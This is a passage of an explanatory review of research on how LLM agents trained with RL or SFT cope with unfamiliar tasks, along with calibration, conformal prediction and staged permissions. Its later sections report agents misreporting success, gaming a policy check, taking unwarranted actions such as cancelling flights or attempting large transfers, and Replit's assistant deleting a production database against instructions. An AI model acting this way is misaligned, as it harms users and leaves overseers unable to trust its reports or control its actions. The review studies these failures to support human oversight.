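| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two environments with the best transfer score high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld gives the agent less to read. The idea is sensible, but it rests on only four environments, and with two properties to choose from, it would be easy to explain almost any ranking. The planning measure is also crude, because it depends on how often one particular model fails, and only 1.5 steps separate ALFWorld's "medium" difficulty from ScienceWorld's "high". Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative, not conclusive.

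### Adding irrelevant detail

Planning is hard to change without changing the task, but a developer can easily give the agent more to read. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added text unrelated to the goal in half of the training runs. In a household chore, for example, the agent might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. The goal, the commands and the rewards stayed the same.

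The table shows the results for the model that started from expert demonstrations. Each figure is its average success rate in the three environments where it didn't receive RL.

| RL training in | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with added detail | Relative gain from the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% | +7.0% |
| WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% | +33.4% |
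| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% | +5.7% |

The added detail prevented nearly all of the average loss from WebShop training, about a third of the loss from Sokoban training and a sixth of the loss from ALFWorld training. It had little effect on the improvement in the training environment, which shrank by 4 points in ALFWorld and 1 point in WebShop, and grew slightly in Sokoban. With the other starting model, which had only brief WebShop training, the detail improved four of the six transfers and lowered both results in Sokoban.

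Liu and colleagues conclude that richer information causes better transfer, but the pattern of gains doesn't quite fit. ALFWorld gives the agent the least to read, so it should have benefited most, but WebShop benefited more, even though its pages were already long. The irrelevant text may instead help by making each situation look slightly different each time, so that the agent can't simply memorise it. Training with text of the same length that never changed would distinguish between the two explanations.

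Too much of it makes the task hard to learn. The researchers recommend increasing the amount until success in the training environment starts to fall noticeably, and leaving some runs without it. A developer who already has a working environment can try this with little effort.

### Training with varied harnesses

An agent can also become dependent on its harness, the software around the model, which stays the same when only the tools and data change. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and varied the harness. They divided it into five parts: the system prompt, the form of the tools, the way results appear, the handling of the history and the prescribed workflow. Each part had three versions, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses.

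They trained on 18 of these combinations, chosen so that every version of each part appeared equally often and every pair of versions from two different parts appeared exactly twice. The agent attempted each task under two similar harnesses. The training tasks were general office and file work. The tests used 18 other combinations and Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, which none of the agents had used in this training. The table shows average success rates over three benchmarks after training with GRPO.

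| Model | Training | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion | None | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| | One harness | 31.1% | 28.6% |
| | 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen, 30 billion | None | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| | One harness | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| | 18 harnesses | 44.4% | 41.2% |

Claude Code is the more demanding test, because the other unseen harnesses only recombined parts the agents had already met. On Claude Code, the smaller agent improved over the untrained model about three times as much after training with 18 harnesses as with one. On JobBench, the benchmark with the hardest professional tasks, training with one harness lowered its Claude Code score from 6.8% to 5.8%, while training with 18 raised it to 14.8%. Varied harnesses also beat a single one with PPO, an older RL method, though the smaller agent gained less from the variety than it did with GRPO.

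The choice of harnesses mattered as well as their number. On the benchmark closest to the training tasks, the smaller agent succeeded 37.3% of the time under unseen combinations after training with one harness, 47.9% after training with 18 picked at random, and 52.8% with the balanced set of 18. Training on all 243 with the same budget also gave worse results than the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the combinations in the test. A plausible reason is that the agent got too little practice with each one. Similarly, Szot and colleagues' models learned less from a small number of tasks spread over 64 apps than from the same number spread over eight.

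On the same benchmark, training the larger agent with 18 harnesses instead of only the original barely changed its success rate under the original harness (59.6% versus 59.8%). Under unseen combinations, the agent trained with 18 harnesses succeeded 58.6% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the agent trained only with the original.

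## Training methods and written guidance for unseen categories

A developer who can't afford more environments can change how an agent learns from the available ones, or give it written guidance for new kinds of task. The most basic choice of training method is between SFT and RL. In January 2025, Chu, Zhai and colleagues published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Agent studies from 2026 support only part of the claim in that title. RL agents cope better when familiar tools change, but SFT agents can handle some of the same changes once their demonstrations include them. There is little evidence that either method helps much in an entirely new environment.

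### SFT against RL

Lv and colleagues note that the earlier work did not cover agents with tools. They compared an RL agent and an SFT agent trained with similar computing budgets, and the RL agent scored higher in all nine tests with altered tools. It also switched more readily to a new tool that did the work of several old ones. When the multiplier in a tool's description changed from 0.5 to 0.1, the SFT agent used the old number more often than the RL agent did. However, both agents did badly when the tools worked in reverse order.

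RL has no consistent advantage in making agents follow the task description. Liu, Lin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method and measured how often it repeated a recorded action when a new task made that action wrong.

| Environment | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
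| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

The two agents did not receive the same amount of training, so the sizes of the differences mean little. But in WebShop, RL made the mistake far more common, while SFT made it slightly less common.

RL has not been shown to outperform SFT in new environments. Liu and colleagues found that performance mostly fell after RL, but they had no SFT-only agent for comparison. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* reports that neither method solved any of the unfamiliar problems.

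### Demonstrations before RL

Developers often use SFT before RL. Liu and colleagues studied the effect of doing SFT first by giving the same RL training to their two starting models. One had seen demonstrations from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, but none from Sokoban. The other had only brief RL training in WebShop. The table shows how much the success rate in another environment changed, as a percentage of its starting value.

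| RL training in | Tested in | Covered by the warm-up | Change without warm-up | Change with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −56.4% | −11.2% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −20.5% | −8.7% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −55.8% | −20.4% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −58.1% | −22.4% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +12.0% | −30.5% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +2.4% | −36.2% |

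The warm-up reduced the loss in every environment it covered. For ALFWorld and WebShop, the researchers used the model's own runs as demonstrations and did not remove the failures. Exposure alone may therefore be enough to preserve the model's performance in an environment.

On Sokoban, the model with the warm-up started slightly ahead, at 14.1% against the other model's 12.5%, but fell behind after RL in another environment. The evidence that the warm-up does harm is thin, because it comes from one environment, where the success rate fell by about five percentage points at most. Liu and colleagues recommend making the demonstrations as broad as possible when the eventual tasks are unknown.

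### Reasoning before each action

The agents in these experiments wrote out their reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues repeated the RL runs without this step, both in training and in testing. Across 17 transfers to other environments, the average success rate was 17.8% with reasoning and 11.7% without it. Removing the reasoning lowered the result in 13 of the 17, and three of the four exceptions were tests in Sokoban. The worst case was WebShop after training in ALFWorld, where one model succeeded on 30.5% of tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. (The paper describes some of its average losses as more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate, so the figures here come from the raw rates.)

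Results in the training environment did not always predict these losses. In three of the seven runs, the agent improved more there without reasoning than with it. For example, removing reasoning raised one model's gain from Sokoban training from 35.7 to 60.7 points, while its success rates in the other three environments fell. Liu and colleagues think an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in the environment where it trained.

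The agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning during training made the difference. The starting models might also have done worse without reasoning in the test. Turning off reasoning in the test for an agent that had trained with it would help separate the effects of reasoning in training and in testing.

### Training in one environment after another

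A developer can train an existing agent on a new category of work, but the agent may forget its old work. To measure this risk, Xi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL in one environment until it stopped improving, then in another. They did this for all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments.

The agent's score in the original environment fell by only 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. Liu and colleagues' Llama model lost far more of its ability in WebShop, but it had trained there only briefly, so a skill may survive later training better if it was learned thoroughly.

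Xi and colleagues trained agents in one environment and then in a second, using 20 pairs of environments. In 15 of the pairs, the agent scored lower in its second environment than an agent trained only there. The average difference over all 20 was 2.3 points, and the worst pair was BabyAI after ALFWorld, with 75.6 instead of 88.8. These results are slightly less favourable than the paper's claim that sequential training matches or exceeds direct training in the new environment.

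Training in a second environment barely improved scores in the three that remained unseen. Scores in unseen environments averaged 3.4 points above the untrained model's after training in one environment and 3.8 points above after training in two. Some pairs helped much more. An agent trained in ALFWorld and then SearchQA gained 24 points in WebShop and about 10 in each of the other two. But five environments were too few to predict which pairs would work.

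The order of training also matters. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that training in an easy environment before a hard one helps. In WebShop, however, the agent trained in the reverse order scored 10.7 points higher.

They also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture. The final results were similar, although ALFWorld and SearchQA scores fell more noticeably during the long sequences. Because this left no unseen environment for testing, the comparison shows only how to cover known categories. That may be enough for a company that can build a training environment for each new line of work.

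### Demonstrations that contain errors

Perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT), which Lv and colleagues developed, keeps SFT but replaces some of the uniformly successful demonstrations with altered versions:

training data = (1 − α) × ordinary runs + α × altered runs

The default value of α is 0.3. The researchers alter runs in three ways:

- Changed feedback. The original run contains an action and its result. The altered run inserts an unexpected result after the action, such as a message that the tool is obsolete, followed by a corrected action and then the original result.
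- Fatal errors. The altered run stops after an error that has no remedy, and the agent's next action is to say that the task can't be done.
- Renamed tools. A language model rewrites the tools' names and descriptions without changing what the tools do.

The model learns to produce the correct continuation of each altered run, as it does with ordinary runs. The table shows the results after 800 training steps. The middle columns give the change in accuracy relative to a test with unchanged tools.

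| Altered runs in training | Misleading tool name | Redirected to another tool | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | 0.2% |
| Changed feedback only | −30.1% | −3.2% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1% | −5.3% | 99.6% |

Each alteration mainly fixes the weakness it resembles, but combining them handles misleading names better than any single alteration does. PAFT raised the rate of correct refusals from 0–0.3% to 97.8–99.6% across the four training stages tested. Including some altered runs matters more than their exact share. When that share (α) was 0.2, the agent refused 90.4% of impossible tasks, and at 0.4 it refused 96.4%.

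An agent that refused everything would also score 100% on impossible tasks. PAFT agents don't refuse everything, since they lost only about 5% of their accuracy when an error message redirected them to another tool. A company would still want to know how often its agent gives up on a task it could have finished, particularly when a tool returns an empty or ambiguous result.

The training resembles the test, which limits what these results show. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the test, but the broad types are the same. For example, the agent practises being redirected in training and is then redirected in the test. PAFT familiarises the agent with certain kinds of trouble, but it may not help with kinds that the training leaves out.

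The PAFT result weakens the idea that SFT inherently leads to memorising. With ordinary demonstrations, the SFT agent lost almost half of its accuracy after a redirection. With PAFT, its loss was close to the RL agent's average loss of roughly 2.5% across three tools. Much of the difference between SFT and RL in these tests therefore seems to come from which situations the agent has practised.

### A penalty for ignoring the task

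PAFT changes the tools and their results but not the task. Liu, Lin and colleagues change only the task, using a method called task-perturbed negative log-likelihood (TPNLL). It is meant to stop an agent from neglecting the goal and predicting its next action from just the page and the history.

The method relies on a number that SFT already computes, the cost of a recorded response:

L = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ log p(token | task, context)

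Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and p is the probability that the model gives to each one. A low cost means that the model finds the response likely. TPNLL has four steps:

1. Take a recorded step, such as clicking "blue" when the customer wants blue sneakers, and compute its cost, L_own.
2. Replace the task with a similar one from the training set, such as a request for red sneakers. Keep the page, the history and the response the same, and compute the cost again, L_other.
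3. Divide the two to get the ratio ρ = L_other ÷ L_own. A high ratio means that the response is much less likely under the wrong task, as it should be.
4. Compare the ratio with its value before training, ρ₀, which comes from a frozen copy of the model. If the ratio has fallen, add a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss:

penalty = λ × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

The default value of λ is 0.3. Suppose that before training the response has a loss of 1.0 under its own task and 1.5 under the other, a ratio of 1.5. Training reduces the losses to 0.2 and 0.24. The model now predicts the response well under its own task, but almost as well under the other, where the customer wants red. The ratio has fallen to 1.2, so the penalty is 0.3 × log(1.5 ÷ 1.2), or about 0.07. There would have been no penalty if the second loss had stayed at 0.3 or above.

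The researchers tested the method on categories they had withheld from training: cooling and two-object chores in ALFWorld, the last task type in each ScienceWorld topic, and 30% of WebShop's product categories. Each figure is the average success rate over three training runs.

| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary SFT | 54.9% | 25.4% | 47.3% |
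| Qwen3-8B, TPNLL | 59.4% | 32.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary SFT | 57.9% | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, TPNLL | 65.1% | 37.0% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary SFT | 26.4% | 30.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TPNLL | 29.9% | 33.2% | 57.2% |

TPNLL improved all nine results, by 3 to 7 points. Some of the gains are no larger than the variation between training runs, but it is unlikely that all nine results improved by chance. The table compares only trained agents, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement on known categories carried over to unseen ones.

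The comparison with the untrained model and the choice of replacement task both turned out to be important. Liu, Lin and colleagues tried three simpler penalties that also make the response less likely under the wrong task but leave out the starting ratio. These penalties gave smaller average gains on Qwen3-8B, and on Qwen3-14B all three did worse than ordinary SFT. When the researchers chose the replacement task at random instead of using a similar one, most of the benefit disappeared, and the ScienceWorld result was 24.7%. A likely reason is that the response already looks wrong for an unrelated task, so the model has nothing to learn from the contrast.

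Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.3 to 0.7 improved the ALFWorld result by 2 points but lowered the other two results by about 4 points each. Training with this method requires more computation, because the model has to score each response under an additional task and the frozen copy has to score it under both.

A version for RL takes some of the agent's below-average responses, pairs them with a similar task, and trains the agent to be less likely to give them for that task too. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, success on the withheld categories rose from 46.7% to 59.4% in ALFWorld (the largest gain in the study), from 22.3% to 26.7% in ScienceWorld and from 70.4% to 74.5% in WebShop. An apparent flaw is that a response that was wrong for its own task might be right for the replacement. For example, choosing red is a mistake when the customer wants blue, but the replacement task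 might ask for red. Removing such cases might improve the method.

### General skills in the model, specific ones in the prompt

The methods so far prepare an agent before it meets a new category of task. Written instructions, called skills, can also help it once it does, if it uses them. Skill0.5, developed by Zhu and colleagues, separates general skills from specific ones. General skills, such as searching a room systematically, apply to every task, so the agent learns them during training and no longer needs them in its prompt. Specific skills, such as what to do after heating an object, stay in a library, and a search program adds the three most relevant ones to the prompt for each task.

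In training, the agent first attempts each task eight times with only the specific skills in its prompt. The next step depends on p, the share of these attempts that succeed.

- If p is zero, the task is hard. The agent tries eight more times with the general skills in its prompt as well. Training then takes the successful attempts and adjusts the model so that, without the general skills, it gives each next token nearly the same probability as it did with them.
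- If p is above zero but no higher than the recent average, the task is medium, and the agent learns from its attempts through ordinary GRPO.
- If p is above the recent average, the task is easy, and the agent may have stopped reading the skills. It makes eight attempts without any, and training compares the results.

The comparison for easy tasks uses these formulas:

u = p − p_none

A_u = (u − ū) ÷ σ

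Here p_none is the success rate without skills, so u is their benefit. The average benefit over recent batches is ū, and σ measures how much the benefit varies between tasks. Training adds A_u to the GRPO advantage of every attempt made with the skills. Suppose the agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts with the skills and six of eight without them, so u is 0.125. If ū is 0.325 and σ is 0.2, A_u is −1. The advantage of a successful attempt then falls from about +0.38 to −0.62, so training discourages even successful attempts.

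It is unclear why this should make the agent read its instructions, since all eight attempts at a task receive the same adjustment whether or not the agent followed the skills in each one. In methods like GRPO, adding the same number to every attempt at a task has almost no effect on average, because its effects on the probabilities of different actions cancel out. Any remaining effect comes mainly from the small number of attempts and from GRPO's limits on each update. Rewarding individual attempts in which the agent demonstrably followed a skill would be more direct.

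Removing parts of the method gives only weak evidence about which ones matter. The full version completed 31 of the 53 unseen ALFWorld chores, compared with 28 without the adjustment for easy tasks and 27 without the training in general skills. Differences this small could easily be chance. All three versions did better than plain GRPO, which completed 23 without any written skills.

Skill0.5 also needs twice as many attempts at hard and easy tasks during training as ordinary GRPO does. More importantly, somebody has to write good instructions for each new category. In the experiments, the library already contained instructions for the unseen chores, so the results apply to work that is new to the agent but familiar to its operator.

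### Written skills and stored memories

An agent can also draw on memories, which are records of its past attempts and need no human author. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even the strongest memory methods do not outperform skill methods. In their WebShop tests on unseen products, for example, every RL method with skills did better than plain GRPO, while every RL method with memories did worse.

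The ALFWorld results are less clear. GRPO with the memory system SimpleMem completed 25 of the 53 unseen chores, more than any skill method except Skill0.5. Results also varied by kind of chore. On heating chores, the skill methods completed between 5 and 14 of 16, and the memory methods between 1 and 7. On two-object chores, three of the four memory methods completed 10 to 12 of 24, while no skill method completed more than 8. The reason is unclear, and the number of chores of each kind is small.

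The two groups also had different information. The skill methods received instructions written for the unseen categories, while the memory methods had trained only on the known ones. This gives the skill methods an advantage that does not come from storing knowledge as instructions rather than records. A fairer test would use the same past attempts for both agents, storing them as records for one and summarising them as instructions for the other.

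Even instructions for the right category did not always improve results. Agents trained with two of the skill methods, SKILL0 and SLIM, completed fewer unseen chores than agents trained with GRPO and given no instructions.

### Learning from attempts at the new task

When nobody has written instructions for a new category, an agent may be able to learn from its own attempts. Zhu and colleagues tested Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model writes comments on its failed attempts and uses them when it tries again. They compared it with ReAct, in which the model reasons before each action but doesn't review its failures. Neither method involved further training. In ALFWorld, Reflexion raised the number of completed chores from 12 to 18 of the 53 in the unseen group, and from 41 to 53 of the 87 in the known group. In WebShop, it lowered success on the unseen products from 11.6% to 4.4%. Reflexion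 may have done worse there because an agent can't tell from a wrong purchase which requirement it missed, while the problem with a failed chore is fairly obvious.

Training an agent to learn across repeated attempts can strengthen this ability, as in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. But the agent then needs extra attempts at each new task, which is fine if a mistake means putting a potato in the wrong place, but not if it means issuing a wrong refund to a real customer. A company that wants its agent to learn this way needs a test copy of its systems, where mistakes have no consequences and the agent can find out whether it succeeded.

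## Recognising an unfamiliar task and limiting what the agent may do

No training method described so far makes an agent dependable on a kind of task it has never practised. An operator can still limit the damage by recognising unfamiliar tasks and restricting what the agent may do until it has shown that it can do them reliably. Recognising them is difficult because a new kind of task can look like an old one and show none of the usual warning signs.

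### Four warning signs

One sign that a task is unfamiliar is that the request is far in meaning from those the agent has practised. To measure this, a program turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then flags any request that is far from all the known ones. But it may miss "I want to return my black sneakers" if the agent has practised buying black sneakers, because the two requests are close even though the procedures differ. It may also flag a request for an unusual product that the agent could easily buy.

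The operator can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this with three models on 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). When the models reviewed finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73% but had succeeded on 35% of the tasks. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance before any work began and 82% after seeing a plausible patch, which then failed. These models had surely practised a lot of programming, so models can be overconfident on familiar work too, and a high estimate is poor evidence that a task is familiar.

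Disagreement between repeated attempts is a third signal, but an agent can make the same mistake every time. An agent that mistakes a return for a purchase may buy a second pair of sneakers on every attempt. On Princeton University's reliability tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, close to the 0.83 of an agent that succeeds on 74.6%. Comparing different models doesn't solve the problem. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether an attempt would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

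Tool errors reveal some unfamiliar tasks, but only if the tools can detect the mistake. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave coding agents work in the business software of a fictional company. The software returned errors for badly formed commands but usually accepted decisions that broke company policy. One agent had to order only from American vendors. It picked vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names instead of using the database's country field, and its code ran without an error. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had done the task correctly.

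### Calibration and selective action

Confidence estimates are calibrated if they match the success rate, so that tasks with an estimate of 80% succeed 80% of the time. To measure the expected calibration error, researchers group tasks by confidence and average the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate, giving larger groups more weight, so perfect calibration gives an error of zero.

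An agent can be calibrated without being informative. If it succeeds on 20% of tasks and always states 20% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its estimates don't help anyone choose between tasks. To be useful for that, the estimates must also tend to be higher for successes than for failures. This is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

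In selective action, the agent acts only when its confidence is above a threshold and hands other tasks to a person. Coverage is the share of tasks on which it acts. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks and its confidence is perfectly calibrated:

| Confidence | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 |

A higher threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more work for people:

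| Act when confidence is above | Coverage | Errors among the actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23.0% |
| 50% | 90% | 17.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 11.4% |
| 90% | 40% | 5.0% |

Suppose 20 return requests then arrive, and the agent states 95% confidence on all of them but completes only six correctly. With the threshold at 90%, it acts on 60 tasks and makes 16 errors, an error rate of 27%. Before the returns arrived, its error rate was lower even when it acted on every task.

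Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates in a familiar environment. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. In ALFWorld, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that it rarely succeeded, as its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

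Training also improved how well confidence separated successful runs from failed ones, though by less. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But training left the success rate at about 36% when the operator attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest confidence. The study trained agents separately for each environment, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to a new one.

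Other ways of estimating confidence have the same gap in their evidence. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activations of three coding models in three environments, but they trained and tested each predictor in the same environment. Their better method in each of the nine combinations of model and environment had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.80 for the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and that averages over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late in long runs.

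### Confidence estimates in unseen domains

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested confidence estimates on new domains. They trained a calibrator, a simple formula that estimates the chance of success from up to 48 features of a run, such as the model's confidence in its words at the first and last steps. They then applied it, without further training, to other sets of questions, which the agents answered using tools. For comparison, they trained another calibrator on each test domain.

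| Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error, transferred | Calibration error, trained directly | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (linked facts) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
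| MMLU-Pro | HLE (very hard questions) | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven sets | GAIA (assistant tasks) | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro and applied to HLE ranked the runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its estimates were off by about 50 percentage points on average. A likely reason is that agents succeed far less often on HLE, so the same warning signs correspond to a much lower chance of success. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier statistical work showing that the relation between confidence and success changes when the overall success rate does. An operator may therefore be able to keep the ranking but will need some checked results from the new category to set the threshold.

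The distance between domains didn't reliably predict these failures. HLE is close to MMLU-Pro in the features the calibrator uses, yet the transfer failed. The transfer to StrategyQA succeeded, although Zhang, Xiong and Wu classify it as a different kind of task. A calibrator trained on seven sets of questions worked fairly well on GAIA, so varied data may help. Agents may also be able to learn to state their own confidence in a way that transfers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that calibration learned through RL in a local environment carried over to noisier web searches and to mathematics. It also reports that calibration depends on the type of tool, so a new tool is a reason to check calibration again.

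### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a confidence estimate with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For an agent, the answers could be possible next actions. The agent could act when the set contains a single action and ask a person when it contains several. The standard method has three steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers that the model was not trained on. Give each a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly.
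2. Sort the scores and choose a cutoff. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2.

The guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the old ones, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets.

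This argument fails when a task belongs to a new category. If the agent has practised only purchases, it may give the right action for a return a very low probability. That action's score will then usually be above the cutoff, so the set will leave it out.

The guarantee can also hide a failing category. If purchases make up 90% of the work and their sets contain the right action 97% of the time, the sets for returns need to contain it only 27% of the time for the average to be 90%:

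0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90

The 90% guarantee applies to all sets taken together. Larger sets may contain the right action more often than small ones, so the agent may be right less than 90% of the time when a set contains a single action.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how often the guarantee fails when the subject changes. They calibrated 16 language models on one of 17 subjects and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The test used multiple-choice questions, not agent tasks. For every model, coverage (how often the prediction set includes the correct answer) was well below the 90% target on some pairs, and for several models it was well below on more than half.

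To correct this, they reweight the old questions by how closely their embeddings resemble those of the new ones. This raised the median coverage for every model and helped most where the standard method had failed badly, but it also made the sets somewhat larger. The method requires a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers. Like any reweighting, it can do little when no old cases resemble the new ones.

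Milder changes can matter too. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the standard method came close to its target on average in a language task, but its results varied more across mixes of subgroups than an adapted method's did. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only how much eight small models were compressed and how randomly they sampled words. These changes could also break the guarantee, so an operator who compresses a model should recalibrate it.

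### Stopping in time

An agent may carry on with a task even after it notices a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has a task the agent should do and a version with one detail changed, such as a missing instruction or a failed tool, so that the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. Scoring by pair also penalises needless refusals, because an agent that always refuses can't pass both tasks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed both tasks in 59.5% of the pairs.

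The models were better at detecting missing tools than conflicting evidence. They passed both halves in 67% of the pairs where the agent lacked a necessary tool, but in only 28% of those where two sources disagreed. In 74% of the cases where the problem emerged only during the task and the agent failed to stop, a tool result had already revealed the problem.

Some agents acted first and noticed the problem afterwards. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted one another. Models were not significantly more cautious when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Three tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have stopped, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. The study doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar categories, and developers have released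 stronger models since. Still, it shows why an operator shouldn't rely on the agent's judgment about when to stop.

Written prohibitions are not enough either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Denying the agent permission to make them is safer, because the software then rejects the command whatever the agent decides.

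### An acceptance test for one new category

Suppose a retailer wants its shopping agent to handle returns as well. In its *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Princeton University recommends setting reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it moves from a sandbox, an isolated test system, to real use. The thresholds should depend on what the agent will do. A test for returns could work as follows:

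1. Define the category and its serious failures before running any trials. A serious failure might be refunding the wrong customer, while a clumsy message would be minor.
2. Collect varied trial tasks, including damaged goods, missing receipts and late requests. Some should be impossible or forbidden, and each of those should have a similar version that the agent ought to complete.
3. Run the trials in a copy of the shop's systems, and check the final records as well as the agent's own report.
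4. Count failures by severity. If any are serious, find the cause, fix it and start again with new tasks.

A single weighted score can't replace these counts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* weights each rule violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on the harm, so 40 minor violations in 1,000 tasks give the same average as ten severe ones.

Even a perfect result leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the true rate of serious failures is r, the probability of seeing none in 60 independent trials is (1 − r)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

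r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

so zero serious failures in 60 trials still allow a rate of about 5%, at 95% confidence. If the shop handles 1,000 returns a month, that could mean about 50 serious failures a month. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 trials without a serious failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995. A single serious failure in 60 raises the upper limit from about 5% to about 8%.

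The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future work. Running 12 tasks five times each gives 60 runs, but if each task ends the same way every time, those runs count as only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit is 22%.

### Wider permission by stages

An agent that passes the sandbox test can start on real returns without full control over them. The retailer could widen its permissions in stages:

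| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Handle whole returns in a copy of the shop | Check every result | No serious failure in 60 varied trials |
| Proposals | Look up orders and propose actions | Approve every action | No serious failure in 299 proposals |
| Reversible actions | Issue return labels that staff can cancel | Check a sample and approve refunds | Few errors, all caught and undone |
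| Limited refunds | Pay refunds up to a small limit | Approve larger refunds and check a sample | A failure rate low enough for the money at risk |

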